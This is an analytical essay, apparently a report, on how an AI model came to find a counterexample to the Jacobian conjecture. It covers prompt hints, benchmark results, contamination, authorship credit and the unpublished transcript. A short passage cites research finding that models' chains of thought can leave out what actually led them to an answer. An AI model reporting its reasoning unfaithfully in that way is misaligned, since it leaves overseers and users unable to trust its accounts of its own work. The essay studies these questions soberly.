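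The models still had to construct their examples, and the four-variable one was not a copy of anything in the prompt. But the first model could tell from the question that a counterexample must exist and that a small one might, and the second had an example to improve on. Neither faced the problem as it had stood a week earlier. Nobody reports giving the same models a neutral question for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the hint.

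A fairer test would not tell the model whether to prove or disprove the statement. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this for recently solved problems in mathematics. A model gets a formal statement with the answer left blank, and for a yes-or-no question it has to fill in the answer and prove it in Lean. The benchmark also rewrites titles that reveal the answer as questions and removes background sentences that point toward the solution.

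### Counting the failures

People who try to repeat a famous result are more likely to post about it if they succeed, which can make a rare success look routine. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had a 5% chance of finding the map in one attempt, and that 50 people each tried once. The chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 92%. If people posted only the successes, readers would not see the 47 or so failures.

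Yao and colleagues avoid this by reporting every attempt. They tested seven models on 40 problems solved in 2026, giving each model one three-hour attempt per problem under each set of conditions. The models could run Python and check their own Lean files. Without access to literature or the web, the best model solved 7 of 40 and some solved none.

Most of the successes came from three less prominent problems that people had solved with short constructions. Of the 21 problems rated most important, the models solved only Stallings' equalizer conjecture in group theory without live web access, and they solved it only once. A single finite example settles that conjecture.

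These numbers also depended on how persistently the models worked. Without prompting to continue, some gave up almost at once. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped in less than half a minute and solved nothing. When the software kept resuming the session and telling the model how much time was left, Sonnet solved 4 problems and GPT-6.1-sol solved 7, up from 2. So two people could give the same model the same problem and get different results just because one of them told it to keep going.

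The Jacobian conjecture is one of the 110 solved problems in the full benchmark, but Yao and colleagues don't report a separate result for it, and they didn't test Claude Fable 5. Their results indicate how often models rediscover solutions in general, so they are only indirect evidence about this map. The Lean requirement may make the general rate lower than the rate for a problem like this, where the formula is hard to find but the proof is short.

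Results on problems that were still open are similar. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, limited to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, one with a counterexample and one with a proof. It also disproved a third, but the benchmark didn't count that result because it cost $405. The other four models settled none.

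A single attempt at a hard conjecture therefore normally fails, even with models released after Claude Fable 5. This makes it more important to know how many attempts Alpöge made, and on how many other problems, because a success in a single attempt would be much more surprising than one success after hundreds.

The success rate can be very different for less famous conjectures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample, which avoids selecting only successes. Models refuted a number of these conjectures in a single pass with standard constructions. One reason is that a conjecture in a paper isn't always something people have tried and failed to solve. Some counterexamples exploited a missing assumption or a wording error, so they didn't refute the intended claim. The Jacobian conjecture was much harder, with a precise statement and decades of failed attempts,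 so high success rates on such samples don't carry over to it.

Failed repetitions would not prove much either. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) warns that results may depend on fine details of the first prompt and the replies that follow, which makes them hard to reproduce. Even a model that succeeds in one run out of ten on average has about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. A few failed attempts with Claude Fable 5 would therefore not show that Alpöge had given it special help.

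Researchers could learn more by asking the public version of Claude Fable 5, without web access, whether the conjecture is true, wording the question neutrally and reporting every run. They could then add one hint at a time, starting with the number of variables, and measure how the success rate changed. This would show how much guidance the model usually needs, but not how much it received in July.

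### When the answer is already in the training data

Repetitions became harder to interpret once explanations of the map appeared. Tao's post of 21 July goes from multiplying polynomials to the finished formula and explains most of the steps. A model trained on that post could produce a convincing derivation by recalling it, even with web search turned off.

Yao and colleagues deal with this by excluding a problem for any model whose training data might extend past the date of the solution. They also exclude it if an earlier model from the same developer found the key mathematics, because they consider the later model to have in effect seen the solution. For the Jacobian counterexample, these rules would leave only three of their seven models: GPT-6.1-sol, GPT-6-luna and Kimi-K3. The rules would exclude Claude Sonnet 5.5 because Claude Fable 5 found the map, and the other three because their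 release dates, which the benchmark uses as training-data cutoffs, fall in August and September.

Web access has an even larger effect. With the live web, the best model in that study solved 27 of the 40 problems instead of 7. In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with web access, the model had fetched a published solution. A model that produces the Jacobian counterexample while connected to the web has most likely just looked up Alpöge's map.

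Some people were puzzled in July when a model answered as if the result didn't exist. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the conjecture was still open. Claude was credited with the discovery, but what Claude Fable 5 worked out for Alpöge didn't carry over to other sessions. The result could reach another session only through the prompt, a search or later training.

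In an informal test, 14 models without web search received the formula with a message from someone who thought they had found a counterexample. Seven confirmed it. Five rejected it, wrongly arguing that the determinant was not constant. One ran out of space before answering, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information before giving a verdict. The verdicts were similar with a second message, which said that a cat had typed the formula by walking on the keyboard.

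These reactions reflect what the models remembered and how well they checked a formula that contradicted their memory. Checking the map takes only routine algebra, so a model can confirm the counterexample without being able to find it. A model that insists the conjecture is open may still be able to find the map if someone asks it to look for a counterexample.

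## How did Alpöge describe the model's share, and how have others divided the credit?

Alpöge has not published an account of who did what. In the 19 July post, he thanked Claude Fable 5 for "working" and did not describe his own part, so others have had to decide how to credit the result. Mathematicians who study the map usually name Alpöge as its finder, while headline writers usually name the AI.

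### What the post gives the model

Alpöge's only words about the model are his thanks to "my other close friend fable for working during the world cup final". Taken literally, "working" does not specify whether the model found the map, whether it worked alone, or whether anything it produced ended up in the formula. Ramos and colleagues carefully paraphrase this as "work leading to the map", but even that goes slightly further than Alpöge did.

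The natural reading is still that the model found the map, or at least did much of the work. Alpöge announces a result, thanks the model in the same message and mentions no other mathematical work. His message would have been misleading if he had found the map himself and only asked the model to check it.

Alpöge doesn't describe his own part in the post. He states that the conjecture is false, without "I found" or "we found". In a mathematics paper, the author thanks people who helped but didn't do enough to be authors. Read that way, Alpöge is the author, and Mathew and the model are in the acknowledgements. But someone who had passed on a friend's question and come back to a finished answer could have written the same post.

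The post is also a joke, and readers have taken Alpöge's jokes too literally before. When he announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, he also had Claude write it out as a "book" of more than 250,000 pages. According to 听雨, the book's first theorem says that a real number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½, and Alpöge later explained that the length was a joke because he finds big numbers funny. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, took the page count seriously and cited it as a sign that the proof was inelegant.

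Alpöge seems to make a habit of calling the model a friend, so the word is weak evidence about the July run in particular. In the mostly serious November announcement, he wrote that he and Claude "had a great time together". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, says that he writes about Claude as if it were another person.

Alpöge also works for Anthropic, which sells the model and gains when it gets the credit. Roytburg reports that the post drew more than 20 million views within two days. There is no sign that Alpöge exaggerated, but he is not a neutral source on the model's share.

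### Who gets named as the finder

Other writers had little except the post to go on, and they credited the discovery quite differently. Their accounts range from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which writes that Fable disproved the conjecture, to Gao, who writes that Alpöge refuted it and doesn't mention a model in connection with the discovery.

| Source | Named as the finder | The model's part |
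|---|---|---|
| Gao | Alpöge | not mentioned |
| van den Essen | Alpöge | Alpöge "had used AI" |
| Cook | Alpöge | a tool he used |
| Monash Lens | Alpöge | a tool he used |
| The Next Web (text) | Alpöge and Fable 5 | joint finder |
| Ramos and colleagues | nobody (Alpöge "announced" the map) | work leading to the map |
| Tao | nobody | a tool for showing the conjecture false |
| Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues | nobody | "helped to find" the counterexample |
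| The Algorithmic Bridge | Fable | finder |

The mathematicians who name Alpöge alone don't claim to know that he had the idea. Van den Essen writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example. A citation needs an author and a title, so van den Essen's reference list names Alpöge as sole author and gives his untitled post the title "A counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture in dimension three". Mathematicians also tend to name an example after whoever announces it. Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with helping to prove and write up Gao's own results, so Gao's omission of the model when crediting the counterexample doesn't seem to come from reluctance to name AI models.

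News stories often credit only the AI in the headline and mention Alpöge further down, as Smithsonian Magazine, The Week and The Next Web did. This is unsurprising, since the AI's role was the news.

### The case for the model

If Claude Fable 5 came up with the formula, it did something a human would certainly get credit for. Practical Ethics (2024), a University of Oxford blog, argues that language models should count as authors because they already do some of the tasks that can earn people co-authorship in the sciences, such as supplying a hypothesis, analysing data or helping to interpret it. Finding a counterexample to a famous conjecture is a much larger contribution than most of those tasks.

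OpenAI went further in crediting a model when it published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in August. In an accompanying statement, which Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes, the company argued that claiming human authorship for a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent what the system had done. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness, but it said the arguments came from the model.

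Fields medalist Tim Gowers reached a similar view about an earlier OpenAI result, the May disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry. According to Quanta Magazine, he pointed out that nobody had credited the solution to a human and said that nobody should.

The July map plausibly belongs in the same category, since none of Alpöge's listed papers is about the Jacobian conjecture and an OpenAI model reached essentially the same map within a day. But OpenAI's principle applies only when the model did all the mathematics, and OpenAI told readers what its staff had contributed. Alpöge has not said what he contributed. If he suggested the scaling symmetry, or the idea of splitting the determinant into two factors that cancel, then much of the discovery was his, but if he only passed on the question, nearly all of it was the model's.

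David Holmes, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that authorship traditionally combines many roles. An author has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for the work, would be embarrassed by a mistake, can answer further questions, and expects others to judge their ability by the result. Holmes says that a language model can't fill all of these roles.

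Alpöge fills some of these roles, and the model may fill the most important one. He published the formula under his own name and would have been embarrassed if it had been wrong. He can also answer questions about the run better than the model can, because a new session has no memory of it, though he hasn't done so. But we don't know who had the idea, so it would be unfair to judge Alpöge's mathematical ability by this map, whether favorably or unfavorably.

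The usual argument against listing a model as an author is that it can't take responsibility for the paper. One reader of Silicon Reckoner argued that whoever gets credit for a publication should also take the blame for its faults, and that blaming software makes no difference to it. Another replied that an AI could still be a co-author, since every human author already answers for the whole paper, including the parts a co-author wrote.

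I think it matters less here than for most results who would take the blame for an error. Readers of a 150-page proof have to trust its author to some extent, while anyone can check Alpöge's map with a few lines of computer algebra. That weakens the argument that a human author is needed to vouch for the result, although it doesn't show that the model deserves to be called an author.

### The case for the mathematician

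The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since it appeared in June, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. Michael Harris, the Columbia mathematician who writes Silicon Reckoner, defends this position but describes it as political. He thinks it reflects a choice about how mathematicians want to organise their work, rather than the meaning of the word "author".

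The declaration rules out Claude Fable 5 as an author, but that doesn't make Alpöge one. His supporters argue that he chose the problem, directed the model and recognised the answer.

Alpöge seems to have chosen the problem, since he took up Mathew's question and set the model to work on it. He deserves some credit for judging the attempt worthwhile. But the conjecture was already on Smale's list of great problems, and anyone who wanted to test a strong model might have picked it.

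Whether Alpöge directed the model is guesswork. In IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, Ambhi Ganesan, who works on AI at the company, attributes the disproof to "somebody who is capable of steering the agent and the model really well". Olivia Buzek, a colleague on the same podcast, says that the conjecture was not beyond humans and that "the model tried more things". Neither mentions any knowledge of the run. Ganesan may well be right that skilled steering generally helps, since experts often get more out of these models, but a model can also succeed with very little steering.

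The model could have recognised the counterexample without help, because the goal was precise and a program can check whether a map meets it. The weakest argument for crediting Alpöge is therefore that the model needed him to recognise it. One blogger claimed that without him the model would have produced polynomials all day and none of them would have meant anything. That might be true if the task were to find an interesting new theory, where someone has to judge what is interesting.

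In many sciences, a senior author sets the scope of a project and vouches for the result, but may not write any of the paper. By that standard, Alpöge could be an author even if the model supplied every idea. Mathematicians tend to be stricter. They usually thank a supervisor who suggests a thesis problem, and make the supervisor an author only for contributing to the solution.

If Alpöge only typed in the question, the counterexample would probably have no author under the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science research. The ACM requires every author to be an identifiable human, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for the work. Alpöge's contribution would probably be too small, and the model, which would have contributed the mathematics, isn't human and can't take responsibility.

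### The person who asked, and the people who came before

Kevin Buzzard made the best case for giving credit for asking questions in his interview with Roytburg. He said that machines are "abysmal" at it because the questions they ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He also pointed out that the great problems are named after the people who posed them rather than those who settled them.

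This is a good argument for crediting Kraus and Keller, but it is less clear that it helps Mathew, who asked about a problem that had been famous for decades. Of all the famous open problems, this one turned out to have an answer that fits in a short message and takes minutes to check, which makes it very suitable for a language model. Mathew made a real contribution if he saw that possibility and said so, but he may only have been curious and got lucky. Alpöge's thanks "for asking about it" are consistent with either.

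Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, objects to a fellow researcher's related argument that AI can't be creative because no AI has independently come up with a question on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. He calls this moving the goalposts. I agree that it's a strange test, since hardly any human has passed it either. But his objection is about what AI can do, and it doesn't show that people who ask good questions deserve no credit for the answers.

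Mathematicians have also asked how much the model drew on earlier work. Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu had been working on a draft about the Jacobian problem before the counterexample appeared, and one version is dated 14 January 2025. On 20 July 2026, the website ulam.ai published a seven-page AI-generated paper about the counterexample. Vasiu said that this paper borrowed notation and concepts from the draft. He also suggested that AI models had been trained on the draft.

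This dispute is the background to Alpöge's September statement that the three deserved credit to the extent that their work came close to the result. It is his only known public comment since July on credit for the counterexample. Vasiu's complaint was about the Ulam paper, whose explanations he could compare with the draft. Alpöge's post contained only a formula in x, y and z and a few values, so there is no borrowed notation to find. Claude Fable 5 may have trained on the draft, but that wouldn't show that it used the draft's ideas.

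Even if it did use them, mathematicians would normally deal with that by citing the draft, though the post cited nothing. Gowers noted that OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but he still didn't think any human should get credit for the solution.

### What Alpöge wrote about the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge was much more explicit in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a long passage from his statement. It begins with Alpöge as the discoverer: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". He then divides the work by stage. He says that early on, while combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, he "guided us to the right situation" in which to apply them. He says Claude then began to leave him in awe, and "far outpaced"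 him near the end.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from this. Marcus stresses the first half, arguing that many people on social media wrongly believe AI solved the problem alone, which he says current AI could not have done. He credits a brilliant mathematician with driving a collaboration over several months, and quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who said that "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time". In *The Strange, Dark Tale*, Singal (2026) stresses the second half and writes that Alpöge gave more credit to Claude. According to 听雨, some commenters on X went further and said that Claude had proved the hypothesis and Alpöge had only pulled the trigger.

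Marcus is right that the statement describes real human guidance, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that Claude could not have found the proof without that guidance. Testing that claim would require running the model without Alpöge. Szegedy's remark is not much help either, since "life choices" could refer to Alpöge's career as easily as to his mathematics.

None of this is a good guide to the work on the Jacobian counterexample in July. Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann hypothesis for years, and the proof had many steps at which he could redirect the work. The counterexample is a formula with 16 terms, which might have come from one good idea. Quanta Magazine also contrasts the Riemann proof, which seems to have depended on Alpöge's expertise, with other recent results from AI. It doesn't say whether the Jacobian counterexample is one of them, but if it is, that is another reason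 not to treat the two cases alike.

The November statement shows that Alpöge will describe his own contribution when he thinks he made one. He described none in July, which is slight evidence that he had less to claim, but he was writing a joke in a few lines and might have left out his own part anyway.

### Results signed by a model

The companies that build these models sign their results differently. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has listed no human authors on the results it has posted since the unit distance disproof in May. It put the name "OpenAI" on its August results, on hundreds of papers released on 6 October, and on three more results later that month. A spokesperson said one paper was the work of everyone at the company. Google DeepMind still names its researchers, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

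A Leiden Declaration co-author complained to Harris that OpenAI was taking "all responsibility and no credit", and called this clever and extremely political. The ACM would not accept OpenAI's signature in any case, because it currently allows neither AI nor collective authors.

Whether Claude is named as an author depends on who publishes a result as well as on who found it. Anthropic puts Claude's name on papers, but in November Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on his own website and in his own name, although he wrote that Claude had been far ahead of him near the end. He posted the July counterexample on his personal X account and never turned it into a paper, so nobody had to choose a byline. Even a byline naming Claude wouldn't have shown how much Alpöge contributed.

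Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, has a more modest solution. It requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by", and to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it the contributor understands. "Contributed by Levent Alpöge" would be accurate for the July map however he and the model divided the work, but he could make both disclosures without revealing who had the idea.

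## Does it matter that the prompt and transcript were not published?

The unpublished prompt and transcript matter a lot for judging what Claude Fable 5 can do by itself, because that depends on the hints it received, how many attempts it needed and what they cost. They do not affect whether the Jacobian conjecture is false, and they turned out to matter little for understanding the map, which mathematicians explained without them.

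### Checking the result

A counterexample is right or wrong regardless of who found it or how. Anyone with a computer algebra system can check this one in minutes, so nobody has to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or the model.

Alpöge's later results were much harder to check, even though he released more material with them. On 23 August he announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that triples of complex numbers can consistently describe every part of it. The question had been open since 1947. He attached a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed and said he had been too excited to explain the result clearly. Another mathematician then wrote a clearer account, and Boris Alexeev at OpenAI formally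 proved a version of the statement. After the Riemann announcement in November, one expert told Quanta that the Lean formalization was the only reason to take the proof seriously.

### Understanding the map

Mathew was complaining about a lack of understanding when he told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". In the same article, Buzzard said that you understand something once it fits in your brain and you can rebuild the result from the idea behind it. For example, he doesn't need a calculator to know that 131 × 137 isn't four million, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. On the morning of 20 July, hardly anyone understood Alpöge's map in this sense. People could confirm that the determinant was −2 without knowing why.

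How the model found the map is a separate question. Human Progress reprints part of a New Scientist report in which Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, says many mathematicians have already verified the formula. The report then says the big question is how it was done, but that line isn't in quotation marks, so the wording may be the reporter's and not Saha's.

Mathematicians could work out why the map works from the formula alone. Tao posted an explanation on 21 July, the day Mathew's remark appeared, and Speyer posted another on 23 July. By September, van den Essen had shown how to derive essentially the same map by hand. These accounts pass Buzzard's test, because someone who remembers the idea of marking a simple root of a cubic can rebuild the map from it. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, was delighted by the joint effort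 to explain the map on a popular blog. In Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*, he called it "only a happy story" because people had come to understand more mathematics.

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, was less impressed. In remarks that Smithsonian Magazine quotes from Mashable, he imagines Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet that says "Cancer can be cured", and asks whether anyone would care. We want to learn from an answer, not just have it. That is a fair complaint about a bare statement that the conjecture is false, but Alpöge's post also gave the counterexample, which mathematicians could analyse without knowing how it was found.

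Blumberg argues more broadly that a counterexample may teach us less than a proof would have. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a related distinction in May, in his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Commenting on OpenAI's disproof, he separates well-known problems that can be solved with a clever argument from those that need new theory. He thinks the first kind is unusual, and notes that many people in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long programs instead of single problems. Solving a famous problem doesn't necessarily advance such a program.

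The Jacobian counterexample has led to further mathematics, none of which required the transcript, though so far this work looks more like a set of consequences than a new theory. In October, de Bondt's *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) converted the three-variable map into a 90-variable counterexample of the special form that Drużkowski introduced in 1983. The paper also gives counterexamples to the Vanishing Conjecture, which concerns repeated second derivatives of powers of a polynomial. Wenhua Zhao had shown that this conjecture is equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture when both are taken in all dimensions. Much of the further work uses such previously known connections to apply the counterexample to other problems. Gao's maps in four and five variables go further, since they aren't padded versions of Alpöge's map.

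A transcript could still help mathematicians by showing the model's failed attempts, which nobody can recover from the finished formula. If the model tried twenty forms before this one, mathematicians might learn from the failures which forms to avoid in other problems.

### Judging the model

In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Tim Gowers measures how hard a proof is by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He counts the length of the hints in bits, so one bit is enough to choose between "look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample". An expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible hints of k bits, so Gowers suggests a difficulty of roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hints are known. He adds that a surprising hint is worth more than its length suggests, so "look for a counterexample" is worth more than one bit if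 almost everyone believes the conjecture.

The same idea shows why a prompt matters so much. Suppose finding Alpöge's map takes five choices with four reasonable options each, as in the earlier estimate based on van den Essen's derivation. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so a prompt that settled all five choices would contain ten bits of hints and leave one case to test. A model with computer algebra might not need that help, because it could test a thousand small cases quickly. It would gain much more from a hint about which five choices to consider. Either hint would fit in a sentence or two, and readers of the post can't tell whether Alpöge gave one.

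Even a brief description of a prompt can be informative, as another AI result from this summer shows. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI got its model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks, by telling it not to give up. If that was the only help, the model needed encouragement to keep working but supplied the mathematical ideas itself.

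Readers also need to know about failures. Melanie Matchett Wood, writing in the same paper as Gowers, points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has produced a supposed proof that was wrong. This applies at least as much to the July post, which doesn't mention any other attempts or problems.

### What OpenAI disclosed in May

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. When OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture, it released the proof, a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, and its models' success rates on the problem with different amounts of compute.

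We therefore know much more about that run than about Alpöge's. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team asked the model whether Erdős was right, so the team doesn't seem to have told it which answer to look for. Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and people then improved the presentation with Codex.

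Arul Shankar, one of the nine, saw that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. It moved quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the reasoning probably showed that the model had used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Nothing comparable is known about the Jacobian run.

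OpenAI's disclosure also had large gaps. Scientific American reported the day after the announcement that no outside expert had seen the model's original output. Smithsonian Magazine describes the published chain of thought as a "rewritten summary", which is a weaker record than an abridged one because its sentences may not be the model's own. Will Sawin, who also contributed to the companion paper, said in Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* that outsiders didn't know how much computing OpenAI had used, how many problems it had tried or exactly how it had set up the system. The success rates show how often repeated attempts at this problem succeeded, but not how many other problems the model failed to solve.

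OpenAI needed outside experts in May more than Alpöge did, because its proof used advanced number theory and was hard to check. That explains why Alpöge didn't need a companion paper, but it doesn't make the run that produced his map any easier to judge.

### Can a model's reasoning be trusted?

Even the full chain of thought might not show how Claude Fable 5 found the map. Turpin and colleagues found that models can leave out what led them to an answer. Gowers raises a similar doubt about the unit distance result. He saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model searches for ideas much less efficiently than people do, but he acknowledged that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step it wrote down.

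This is a reason to be careful with the model's explanations, but not with the rest of a transcript. The prompt would show which hints Alpöge gave, whatever the model later wrote about them, and the tool calls would show which programs it ran. If the log showed the model solving equations for unknown coefficients and copying the answer into its reply, we would know where the coefficients came from, even if the reply described a geometric idea. If the log showed only a final check of the determinant, we still wouldn't be sure how the model found them.

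It is unclear how much of this material still exists. In the thread with j2kun, one anonymous commenter said that Anthropic no longer gives users the model's actual thinking, and another replied that an employee such as Alpöge might well have it. A commenter in the same thread offered a cynical explanation for the secrecy, that AI companies mystify their results to make AI look magical, but gave no evidence about this case. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has publicly given a reason for not releasing the transcript, and the post doesn't show that anyone deliberately decided to withhold it.

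### The July post and the Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 2 June, less than seven weeks before Alpöge's post. A working group of 16 people wrote it after a conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. It makes recommendations and has no means of enforcing them. The post follows some of them and ignores others:

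| The declaration's recommendation | Alpöge's post |
|---|---|
| Disclose AI tools and computing resources | Names Claude Fable, but no other tools and no amount of computing |
| Make the work easy to review | Gives the formula, the determinant and three points to check |
| Follow the principles of open science | Makes the map public, but not the process |
| Keep humans responsible for correctness | Appears under Alpöge's name, without discussing responsibility |
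| Give credit to humans, not automated systems | Thanks Mathew and the model side by side |
| Find and credit earlier work, or say that this isn't possible | Cites nothing |
| Help the public understand AI-assisted results | Offers no explanation |
| Publish in peer-reviewed venues (addressed to mathematical organizations) | Appeared only on X |

The post is strongest on review, since few famous problems have had a solution so easy to check. It is weakest on attribution, though Alpöge partly made up for this with his September statement about the three earlier researchers.

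OpenAI's August results show why attribution can depend on knowing how a result was found. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University found that one proof relied on an argument from his 2016 paper and presented it as new. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some colleagues traced the key step of another proof to papers from 2016 and 2019. They could check this because OpenAI had published nearly 250 pages of mathematics. The Jacobian counterexample is a formula with 16 terms and has no intermediate steps to compare with older papers, so a transcript might be the only way to find out whether the model used an argument from one.

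The declaration also warns against announcing results informally without the "information necessary for scientific evaluation". Readers can fully evaluate the map from the post, but it includes almost none of the information they would need to evaluate the model. The declaration separately objects to using particular mathematical tasks to measure the general reasoning ability of commercial products. Alpöge didn't present the result as such a measure in the post, but many readers took it that way.

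The declaration never mentions prompts or transcripts. Alpöge could have met its recommendation on tools with a short paragraph naming the model version, the software and the amount of computing he used. That would have filled several gaps in the public record, but readers still wouldn't know what he had asked the model to do.
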